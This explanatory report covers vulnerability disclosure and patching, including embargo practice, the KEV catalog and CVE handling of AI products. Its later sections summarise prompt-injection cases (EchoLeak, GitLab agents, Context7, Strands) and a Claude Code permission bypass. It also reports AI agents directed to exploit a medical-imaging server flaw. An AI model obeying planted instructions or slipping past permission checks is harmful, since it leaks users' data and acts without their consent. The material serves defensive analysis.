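Organisations as a whole fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, and the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as quoted by Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*. Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, reports that 38% were fully fixed the year before.

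Heaton concludes that three-quarters of the flaws "did not get patched in time". The 26% includes only complete repairs, though, and an organisation may have patched most of its machines and missed a few. Most of the organisations in the data were probably private companies with no deadline to meet. The workload also grew, as CISA added 324 flaws between January and 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

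Verizon's numbers cannot show whether a listing speeds up repairs, because they cover only listed flaws. Without the catalog, organisations might have taken 80 days, or the same 43. Comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones would not settle the question either, because attackers prefer flaws in popular products that give them a lot of control, and security teams would tend to fix those first even without a listing.

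A better test would compare flaws that are equally serious and equally common, or measure how patching speed changes in the days after a flaw is listed. CISA is well placed to do this for federal agencies, since BOD 22-01 required them to report on every listed flaw. For now, the case for the catalog is mostly theoretical. If attackers use only a few per cent of flaws, a team that can patch only some of its systems will prevent more attacks by fixing those flaws first.

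A listing also has effects beyond the directive. NIST prioritizes listed flaws when it adds data to records, and several companies' vulnerability scanners flag them automatically. A hospital with no duty to follow CISA may still see a KEV warning at the top of its scanner's report.

### What the catalog misses

CISA can add a flaw to its catalog only after someone has been attacked, so the catalog cannot help the first victims. This matters more when attackers move quickly. Of the exploited flaws in the data behind BOD 22-01, attackers had used 42% by the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. BOD 26-04 partly makes up for this delay by also setting deadlines for unlisted flaws.

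Those deadlines depend on someone answering the SSVC questions. According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers on automation and technical impact for every CVE. But only 45.8% of CVEs had them on the day CISA issued the directive, Garrity wrote in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells automated answers and claims to cover 90%. FedRAMP's rule for cloud companies is simpler. They must assume attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise.

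CISA also used to publish a weekly vulnerability bulletin, which listed newly recorded flaws by CVSS severity, whether or not anyone had exploited them. According to Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, it ended the bulletin on 28 September 2026 as a result of BOD 26-04's instruction to set priorities by real-world risk. By then a typical week brought about 1,800 new records, and grouping them by severity encouraged readers to prioritise flaws that way, a habit CISA was trying to end. But small organisations without a scanner have lost one way of hearing about a flaw before attacks begin.

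The catalog is also written for people who run software rather than people who make it. Each entry names the original vendor and product. If another company has built the faulty component into its product, CISA tells customers to ask that company for a patch. A downstream developer has to work out for itself that an entry affects its product, much as suppliers had to with Log4j.

According to CISA's page, a flaw can be listed in the catalog only if it has a CVE number and clear instructions for fixing it, as well as proof that attackers have used it. Even if thousands of people were using the same jailbreak, CISA could not list it until it had a CVE number and clear instructions for agencies to follow.

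## How does an embargo warn many vendors without arming attackers?

CISA's alerts and the KEV catalog deal mostly with flaws that are already public. An embargo covers the time before a flaw is public, and it works only as long as everyone told about the flaw keeps it secret and nobody else finds it.

### One finder and one vendor

In the simplest case, a researcher finds a flaw in a company's product and reports it privately. The company confirms the problem and releases a patch, and the two publish the details on an agreed date.

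The researcher usually sets a deadline so that the company can't delay the repair indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has had one of the best-known deadlines. Natalie Silvanovich, a member of the team, describes the policy it adopted in 2021 as "90 + 30" in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Vendors got up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and users got another 30 to install the patch before the team published the details.

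According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*, no single embargo length is correct for every flaw. Complicated flaws take longer to fix, and so do simple flaws that affect many companies. Some disclosure dates have little to do with the repair. Researchers want to present new work at the big security conferences in August, and CERT/CC often gets more reports a few months beforehand.

Those who know about a flaw sometimes have good reason to publish ahead of the agreed date:

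- attackers are already using the flaw, or are known to have found it;
- the vendor does not reply, denies the flaw, or is not acting in good faith;
- the vendor has privately reached all known users and they have installed the patch.

Finders may delay publishing a flaw, for example when the vendor is making honest progress or when the flaw could endanger people. If the finder and the vendor can't agree, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can give a neutral opinion.

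CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines an embargo as an informal agreement not to publish information about a vulnerability until some future time. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, it is not a contract, and anyone can refuse it or leave. People who leave early may not hear about the next flaw. An embargo needs a definite end date, usually a few days to a few months away, and the parties should not keep extending it. When it ends, they may publish but do not have to.

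During an embargo, even announcing that a particular feature of a product has an undisclosed flaw may be enough for a skilled person to find it. If the flaw becomes public early, CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises everyone to end the embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have. A vendor without a patch can still help its customers by confirming that it is working on one. CERT/CC recommends against punishing the person who leaked the flaw, though others may choose not to work with them again.

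### The order in which things should happen

CERT/CC has also designed Vultron, a protocol for organisations that are handling the same flaw. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* sets out its goals, using a model that Householder and Spring published in 2021. The model tracks six events:

1. The vendor learns of the flaw.
2. A fix is ready.
3. Users have the fix installed.
4. The public learns of the flaw.
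5. Someone publishes an exploit.
6. Someone observes attacks.

Ideally, each of the first three events happens before each of the last three, which gives nine preferences about order. The model adds three more: the public should hear about a flaw before anyone publishes an exploit, the public should hear about it before attacks begin, and if both an exploit and attacks are coming, the exploit should come first. The reason for the last preference is that attackers are further ahead of everyone else if attacks come first, and it is not an argument for publishing exploits.

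Ideally, users have the fix before the public hears of the flaw, but this is often impossible. Users who have to install a patch themselves need to hear about it, and an announcement to all of them is public. A company that runs the software on its own servers, such as one with a hosted chatbot, can quietly repair it first.

Log4Shell did badly by this measure. Apache learned of the flaw first, which satisfied three of the twelve preferences, but attacks and public discussion both began before the official release.

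### Several vendors

When several companies have the same flaw, one company's patch can expose the others. An attacker can compare the software before and after the update to see what changed, then look for the same mistake in a rival's product. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) warns vendors of this risk in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). Each company therefore has an interest in when the others publish.

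FIRST groups vendors by their place in the supply chain. Upstream vendors supply downstream vendors, and peer vendors are at the same level as each other. Peers may use the same upstream code, as Red Hat and SUSE both do with Linux, or they may have written separate programs that implement the same technology. FIRST recommends that companies set up contacts with all of these vendors before they need them, and choose one lead coordinator when several are involved.

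The company that writes the original patch usually hears about a flaw first, because nobody downstream can do much without the patch. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* suggests waiting to tell downstream vendors and the people who run the software. Internet and cloud companies sometimes hear early if they can block attacks before a patch exists, or if others need their services to distribute it. That creates a fairness problem, since a coordinator that tells one cloud company has to explain why it did not tell a competitor.

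CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* sets out Vultron's rules for widening the group. They favour agreeing an embargo with a few parties first and then asking newcomers to accept it, since a large group may never agree on a date. If people propose different end dates, the earliest one applies until the group agrees to change it. A newcomer should accept the embargo before seeing the report.

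Companies also have their own disclosure deadlines, and a coordinator can work around some of the differences by staggering the warnings. If an embargo has three weeks left and one affected vendor always publishes within seven days, the others can wait two weeks before telling it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Policy Formalization* compares this to cooking a Thanksgiving dinner, where dishes take different times but must all be ready together. If one vendor insists on an embargo of at least 90 days and another on at most five, the coordinator could warn the first 85 days before the second.

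Giving vendors different embargo deadlines fails when a vendor with a long deadline depends on one with a short deadline. A phone maker may need months to test an update on its devices, but it cannot start until the operating system's developers have written the fix. If those developers have a policy of publishing within days, a person has to negotiate the timing.

### The arithmetic of a secret

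Suppose that each of *n* parties has the same probability *p* of leaking during the embargo, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep the secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, the probability of a leak is about 10% with five parties and 64% with fifty.

CERT/CC repeats the calculation for a much more careful group, in which each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. The chance that at least one party leaks is about 1% with ten parties, 10% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand. An embargo could involve that many parties, since CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about Log4j and is fairly sure it missed some. Log4j had no embargo, but at the same 1 in 1,000 rate, an embargo with 1,643 parties would have about an 81% chance of leaking.

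Nobody has measured *p*, and the independence assumption is doubtful. Vendors on the same mailing list could all lose the secret in a single break-in, in which case the formula overstates the risk. It understates the risk if parties added later are more careless, and CERT/CC expects a wider group to include people who are not used to embargoes. The risk also grows with time, since a party that keeps a secret for a week may not keep it for six months. CERT/CC considers a short embargo a more reliable protection than a small group, because a coordinator often can't leave out vendors whose products have the flaw.

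### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known embargo among rival companies concerned two flaws in processors. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can time its own memory reads to detect those traces and work out data it should not be able to see.

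Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, and Spectre let one trick another program into exposing its secrets. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected designs from Intel, AMD and Arm. The three companies had each adopted the same general method of making processors faster, whereas the browser makers shared a faulty component, Angle. The processor flaws are therefore a closer parallel for a weakness that rival AI models might share.

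Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology, found them independently over the following months. Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen around the end of August, but the companies and researchers eventually agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

The processor companies needed outside help with the repair. Operating systems had to separate their memory more fully from ordinary programs, and cloud companies were badly exposed because unrelated customers share the same machines. The group grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some of the Linux developers.

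Many others, including smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system, learned of the flaws from the news. Intel did not warn the US government either, and later explained to members of Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some of its Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before the government found out. CERT/CC also got no warning, and its first public note on the flaws recommended replacing the processor. It soon changed that advice to installing updates.

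The secret leaked mainly through the fix. Linux developers work in public, so in late 2017 anyone could read the changes that protected against Meltdown. The developers described them as general hardening, but outsiders wondered why they were rushing in a large change that would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's processors, explaining that these did not let a program reach protected memory while guessing ahead. This was a strong hint about what was wrong with Intel's. The technology site *The Register* reported the story on 2 January, and researchers began to reconstruct the attack. Google and the others published on 3 January, six days early.

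After seven months of secrecy, the companies were only partly ready. The largest cloud providers had already protected many of their machines, but some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing them. But no known attack used either flaw before publication, so the embargo may still have given the companies useful time to prepare.

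The disclosure of a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, went rather better in 2008. Dan Kaminsky had found a way to make DNS servers store false addresses, which could send people to an attacker's website. He met engineers from the main vendors in March, and they released patches together on 8 July. The patches made forging DNS answers much harder in general, so they did not reveal his particular method. He asked other researchers not to speculate about it until he explained it at a conference in August. A security company accidentally published the details on 21 July, and working exploits followed within days, but administrators had already had almost two weeks to install the patches.

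### Does publication speed up repairs or attacks?

Finders set deadlines because they believe that the threat of publication makes vendors work faster, and there is some evidence that it does. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used vulnerability data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source developers were quicker than closed-source companies, and vendors responded faster to severe flaws. The data are old, and many vendors now have security teams and automatic updates that did not exist then.

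Patches also help attackers. Using data from computers set up to attract attacks, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked after a vendor patched a previously undisclosed flaw, then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. This fits the idea that attackers read patches to learn about new flaws, and it means that users who are slow to install a patch can be most at risk in the weeks after a successful embargo ends.

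Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimated that the average time between a patch and exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five in 2023. VulnCheck found that about a third of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record appeared. Both figures cover only exploited flaws, and VulnCheck's includes many that attackers knew about before the vendor did. Neither figure measures how often a patch leads to an attack or how much AI has contributed.

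Silvanovich argues that AI now lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that zero days is "a reasonable, though imperfect" assumption for how long they need. If so, Project Zero's extra 30 days only give users a false sense that the details are still secret. Her figure is a modelling assumption rather than a measurement, but her team is well placed to judge because it does the same kind of work.

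In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), the programmer Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) describes giving three AI models a public change to Linux and asking whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it as one. When he gave them only the altered code, without the developers' description, one model rated it as certainly a security patch, one as probably a security patch, and one as probably not. He ran each test once and had no comparison group, so this shows only that such screening is possible. Screening every change to a public project this way would be cheap.

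### When outsiders find the same flaw

The change Kaufman used came from an embargo that had just collapsed. Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They let an attacker take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim privately reported them to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public mailing list for networking code. On 7 May he sent the details to a private list for Linux distributors.

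Someone outside the group published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day, five days before the embargo was due to end. According to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, by the security blogger jericho (2026), a well-known researcher had linked to the public fix without comment, and another, who had no inside information, had recognised it as a security repair and worked out the attack. Kim then released everything with the distributors' agreement, although one of the two flaws still had no patch.

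The leak formula would not have accounted for this, because nobody in the group talked. The group could also have lost the secret through independent discovery. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did. Jericho points out that researchers have been finding the same flaws for at least 25 years, and gives the example of a Windows flaw that at least six parties had found by 2009. AI tools make such overlap more likely, because people who use similar tools on the same code tend to get similar results.

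Suppose there is a 30% chance that an outsider rediscovers and reveals the flaw during the embargo, whatever the insiders do. With *p* at 2%, the chance that the secret fails rises from 10% to 37% for five parties, and from 64% to 75% for fifty. The small group's advantage shrinks, and the main way to reduce the risk of rediscovery is to shorten the embargo.

Linux maintainers have gone furthest in accepting this. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people who found a flaw with AI to treat it as public and report it openly, but to keep back the code that triggers it. For other flaws, the kernel's security team will delay a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

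Others have kept longer embargoes but cut them sharply:

| Organisation | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| CPANSec, which handles flaws in packages for the Perl programming language | 28 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |

CPANSec (2026) treats its period as a recommendation and will extend it for maintainers who ask. Anthropic announced its change on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), and the change takes effect in 2027, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). Project Zero's dates come from *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). All three periods are much longer than the 72 hours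 after which an AI company in the CVE pilot may itself assign a CVE number to a flaw.

The case for shorter embargoes is strongest for popular open-source code, which many people are scanning with AI. A flaw in an obscure product or in private code may still stay hidden for months. Shorter deadlines also depend on vendors being able to work faster. CERT/CC warns that a rushed patch may be incomplete, and Kim started looking at this part of Linux because the fixes for an earlier flaw were incomplete. Kaufman thinks AI can speed up defenders too, which could make an embargo of a few days long enough to be useful.

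### Governments inside the embargo

Some companies can't promise to keep a flaw to themselves, because the law requires them to report it. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that provide network products in China to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. The duty applies even if there is no patch and nobody has exploited the flaw. The same regulations forbid passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in five companies' products could report it to each of them, but apparently not to a foreign coordinator.

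The ministry appears to take the deadline seriously. According to Chinese media, it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government about Log4Shell, which one of its engineers had reported to Apache.

Critics fear that a government will use what it learns to attack others before a patch exists. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, traced how the ministry shares flaw reports with other bodies, some with links to China's intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has publicly followed a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. China's government could reply that it needs early warning to protect its own networks, the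 same reason other governments want to hear about flaws.

The European Union's rule is narrower. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, but under the act's timetable the reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA.

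In 2023, while the act was under negotiation, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that governments would collect unpatched flaws and might use them for spying or lose them to hackers. The usual reply is that the duty covers only flaws attackers already have, so the reports reveal less than they would under the Chinese rule. The act also lets the national team delay passing on a report if spreading it would be dangerous. But a flaw known to one group of attackers may be new to some governments, and a collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

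Vultron treats a company that must report to a government others distrust like one that always publishes quickly. The group can tell it late or let it learn of the flaw from the public announcement. If the company must report within 48 hours, the group could tell it two days before everyone publishes. Its government would then have little time to use the information, but the company would have only two days to prepare a patch, and its customers would probably be exposed for longer than anyone else's. There is no agreed list of governments to distrust, and Vultron leaves each party to decide who counts as an adversary. A Chinese company could have the same doubts about American rivals that share information with CISA.

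## Which AI flaws already travel through this system?

Flaws in the software around AI models already get CVE numbers, alerts and patches, much as flaws in browsers or file servers do. Prompt injection is harder to classify, but it now appears in CVE records too.

### One flaw in an AI gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway from the company BerriAI. An AI gateway is a program that passes requests from an organisation's applications to the AI models they use. LiteLLM works with more than 100 model providers, so developers can switch providers without rewriting their applications. It can also connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

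CVE-2026-59822 was a flaw in the login check for those tools. When a request arrived with an invalid key, LiteLLM could fall back on another login method and accept the sender anyway. Anyone who could reach the server could use a made-up credential to call the tools and, through them, the services they connect to. The official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), lists the flaw under two long-standing classes, improper authentication and missing authentication, and does not name the finder.

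| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By about the end of May | LiteLLM releases version 1.84.0, which contains the fix. |
| 7 July | GitHub, the code-hosting company, reserves a CVE number. It is a CNA. |
| 8 July | GitHub publishes the record with a CVSS score of 8.8. |
| 9 July | CISA adds its SSVC answers: no known exploitation, automatable, partial impact. |
| 23 July | A database of flaws in Python packages publishes its own entry. |
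| 2 September | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog. |
| 16 September | Federal agencies reach the deadline in the catalog. |

LiteLLM fixed the flaw more than a month before the CVE record appeared. In Dholakia and Jaffer's *May Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer announced payments for people who report flaws and asked users to upgrade when they could to version 1.84.1, which combined four weeks of security fixes. Users who did so promptly were protected from this flaw before it had a CVE number. But LiteLLM's code is public, and the release notes described the repair in one line about tightening a fallback, so an attacker who read them closely could also have learned of the flaw early.

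The catalog entry, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) reproduces, gave agencies a 14-day deadline and told them to assess how exposed each machine was to the internet. Under the table in BOD 26-04, a gateway on an internal network would get 14 days and one on the open internet would get three.

No model developer had to do anything, and the repair was the same whether a customer used LiteLLM with Claude, Gemini or an open-weight model. Users who could not upgrade could switch off the MCP connections or block access to them, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages.

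eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that another of the seven flaws CISA listed on 2 September was in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. LiteLLM had already repaired a separate flaw involving Starlette. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) explains that LiteLLM decided which page a visitor was requesting by relying on an address that Starlette rebuilds from information the visitor supplies, so a visitor could sometimes reach management pages without logging in. Two outside researchers, Le The Thang and Kim Ngoc Chung, reported it. Like the browser makers that shared Angle, AI developers who build on Starlette can learn of its flaws through the same records.

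### Scanners and AI libraries

NIST's cutback in enrichment matters for AI libraries because many of their records lack standard product names. GitHub's record for CVE-2026-59822 listed the vendor as BerriAI but had no standard name. NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026) still had no NIST assessment shortly after publication. By 13 July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), the copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, included a standard name and a second severity score of 8.2. The standard name lists the vendor as "litellm", so a scanner that searched for BerriAI would not have found it.

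NIST seems to have enriched the CVE record for this LiteLLM flaw within five days, seven weeks before the flaw entered the KEV catalog. LiteLLM is popular, and federal agencies may use it, so this is a poor guide to how quickly NIST enriches records for smaller libraries.

Package databases fill part of the gap. Many AI libraries are Python packages, and the OSV entry lists every vulnerable LiteLLM release under the name that Python's installer uses, so developers whose tools check package names can get an exact match without the NVD. IT departments that rely on a general scanner may wait longer. Rapid7 (2026), which sells such a scanner, added its check for the flaw on 11 September, 65 days after the record appeared and nine days after CISA listed the flaw.

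In August 2026, the security company Expel looked at whether three major scanners had checks for the flaws most likely to be exploited in each of ten AI tools. The scanners had checks for all of those flaws in Langflow and Ollama, but for only 44% in Anthropic's Claude products, 33% in Flowise and 22% in Hugging Face's products. Most of these figures are based on three flaws per tool. The real coverage may be better, because one of the scanner companies rarely publishes its list of checks.

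A record can also save work for people who don't have the product. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, marked the flaw as not relevant because it doesn't package LiteLLM, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-59822*.

### AI products in the KEV catalog

LiteLLM has been in the catalog three times in 2026, and other AI products have joined it:

| Listed | Product | CVE number | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
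| May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication |
| March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection |
| May 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection |
| June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection |
| August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection |
| September 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | Improper authentication |
| November 2026 | MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968 | Path traversal |

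Langflow lets people build AI workflows by dragging blocks around a screen. When Langflow first entered CISA's catalog, attackers had already used the listed flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, according to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*. Other governments pass these listings on. Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, announced the August listing in *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

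CISA listed the first LiteLLM flaw after attacks that began within days of the flaw becoming public, as Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*. The second flaw let any logged-in user run commands on the machine hosting the gateway, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China gave AI agents a list of university addresses in East Asia and told them to gain control of the machines. The agents found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source AI program for medical images, and exploited it in about 11 minutes. Their operator then pointed them at a second university that ran the same software. The attacks began on 8 September, and CISA listed the flaw 11 weeks later, on 23 November. An embargo could not have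 helped the first victims, because the attackers found the flaw before any defender did.

KBY Technologies counted 324 flaws added to the catalog in 2026, and at least six of them, about 2%, were in AI products. All seven flaws in the table are mistakes that programmers also make in non-AI software, and none is a flaw in a model.

### Flaws in an AI coding tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can read a user's files and run commands on their computer. It asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but in versions before 1.0.111, code inside the folder could run before the user answered. An attacker could have hidden such code in a public project and waited for someone to open it. Anthropic fixed the flaw and published an advisory, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536. A related flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious project send out a user's data in versions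 before 2.0.65.

By August 2026 Expel was tracking 50 CVE records linked to Claude. It found that the exposure lay "entirely in the agentic tooling layer", meaning the programs that let the model act, and not in the model itself. The fixes arrived as new versions of those programs. Claude Code normally updates itself, so many users will have received its fixes without doing anything.

CVE-2025-54795 is closer to a model flaw. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a risky command, but an error in how it read commands let some run without permission. To exploit this reliably, an attacker first had to get the model to read text that led it to issue the command. The CVE record covers the faulty permission check, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20 without having to make the model immune to planted text.

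### Prompt injection as the boundary case

The Common Weakness Enumeration has had a class for this problem since 2024, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". LLM stands for large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The class covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the developer's instructions from somebody else's text, according to a copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

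GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces an October 2026 record, CVE-2026-96893, that shows how CNAs use the class. The flaw was in GitLab, software that teams use to store and work on code, some versions of which include AI agents. A logged-in user could insert specially written content into an agent's instructions, and the agent might then run commands that appeared to come from other users. A GitLab employee found the flaw. GitLab, which is a CNA for its own products, reserved the number on 23 September and published the record on 13 October. The record includes the affected versions, a CVSS score of 7.3 and a solution (upgrading GitLab), but not which AI model the agents used.

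The repair usually belongs outside the model, as a comparison with the first LiteLLM flaw in the KEV catalog helps show. That flaw was an SQL injection, in which an attacker disguises a database command as data. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives everything as one run of text, and according to the CWE-1427 entry there is often "no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

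The company that builds the application has more dependable options. It can keep untrusted text out of the prompt, ask a person to approve risky actions, or run the agent where it cannot reach private files. It can also release a new version on its own schedule, while the model may belong to another company. The CWE-1427 entry lists six stages at which the weakness can arise, and only one is the model's training. The rest concern design, code, configuration and how developers combine the model with other software.

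Two more records that cite CWE-1427 follow this pattern. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building AI agents, asked for a person's consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could turn off that step. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. Context7 supplies software documentation to AI coding agents. Its flaw, CVE-2026-75130, let an attacker plant instructions in the material it sent them, and the agents might then leak passwords or delete files. An agent built on any company's model could have received the planted text, so one record for Context7 can warn the users of many different agents.

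These repairs close one route to the model, but the model remains susceptible. Somebody may find another route into GitLab's agents, and it would probably get its own CVE number because GitLab could fix it separately.

The boundary of CWE-1427 is blurred. Under its guidance, a different class may fit better when the text comes from a third party that the product should not have trusted, or when the problem is a jailbreak. But prompt injection usually involves third-party text, and some CNAs do file such cases under CWE-1427, including Context7. Others use an older class. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, and filed it under CWE-77, command injection, which is the parent class of CWE-1427. Researchers at Aim Security, who called the flaw EchoLeak, had shown that instructions hidden in an email could make Copilot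 leak private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

### How many CVE records concern AI?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 with a system of AI agents. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. There were three categories:

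- **Non-AI:** the flaw has nothing to do with AI.
- **AI supply chain:** an ordinary vulnerability in software that AI products depend on, such as the LiteLLM flaws.
- **Adversarial AI:** a flaw that involves an attack on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data or malicious prompts.

About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of all records) concerned the supply chain, and the rest (0.52%, or about 670 records) were adversarial. The system also sorted the adversarial records by NIST's 2025 list of attacks on machine learning, and some kinds of attack hardly appeared. Adversarial records became more common from 2024.

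Small errors could change the adversarial figure a lot, because the category is tiny compared with the whole list. If the agents had misclassified one in every 400 ordinary records as adversarial, about 320 of the 670 adversarial records would be mistakes. The two-to-one split between supply chain and adversarial records is therefore less certain than the finding that AI accounts for a small share of the list.

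Later counts use other definitions:

| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maugeri, 2021–2025 | Any record that the AI agents judged relevant to AI | About 2,000 |
| Expel, August 2026 | Flaws it tracks in products from 50 AI vendors | Over 1,250 |
| GCVE, 15 October 2026 | Records that cite CWE-1427 | 19 |
| CIRCL, 17 November 2026 | Records that cite CWE-1427 | 29 |

Expel's total is newer but lower than Maugeri's because Expel counted by vendor, while Maugeri searched the whole list. Counting by vendor includes every bug in an AI product, however ordinary, but misses prompt injections in products that are not mainly about AI, such as GitLab. The total also depends on what is considered an AI product. Expel includes n8n, a workflow automation tool that can connect to AI models but has many other uses, and n8n accounts for 161 of the records.

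The 29 records for CWE-1427 undercount prompt injection flaws, because they omit EchoLeak and CNAs may have filed other cases under older classes. The count rose from 19 in a month, which could mean that there were more flaws or that more CNAs had learned to use the class. These counts are not meant to include flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as the one in Rejetto HFS.

Expel also reported that only 4.2% of the AI-related flaws had evidence of exploitation, counting proof-of-concept code and a high predicted risk as well as real attacks. That figure may largely reflect Expel's choice to profile three flaws for each of ten tools. For nine of those tools, it listed exactly three flaws with such evidence.

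### Are AI systems just software?

CISA's position is that AI is a kind of software system. In a 2023 article, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, CISA's Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued that the people who secure AI should use existing practices, including CVE numbers and software bills of materials that list models and their data. Spring made the same case in *AI Systems Are Software Systems*, a talk at a 2026 conference on vulnerability management.

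The records so far mostly support them. MITRE, which runs the CWE as well as the CVE system, agrees that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to weaknesses found in most kinds of software. In April 2026 it created a category for the exceptions, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. It has just four members:

- recognition systems that cannot cope with deliberately altered inputs;
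- products that fail to check what a generative model produces before using it;
- CWE-1427;
- unsafe settings for running a model.

In the notes to that category, MITRE acknowledges that it is "still difficult to distinguish" common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Engineers need to know the weakness to make a lasting repair. In SQL injection, the weakness is code that mixes commands with data. "Prompt injection" describes only the attack, and the weakness behind a particular case might be the model's training, the way an application assembles its prompts, or excessive powers given to an agent. MITRE adds that much recent research has focused on attacks and that work on the weaknesses is at an early stage.

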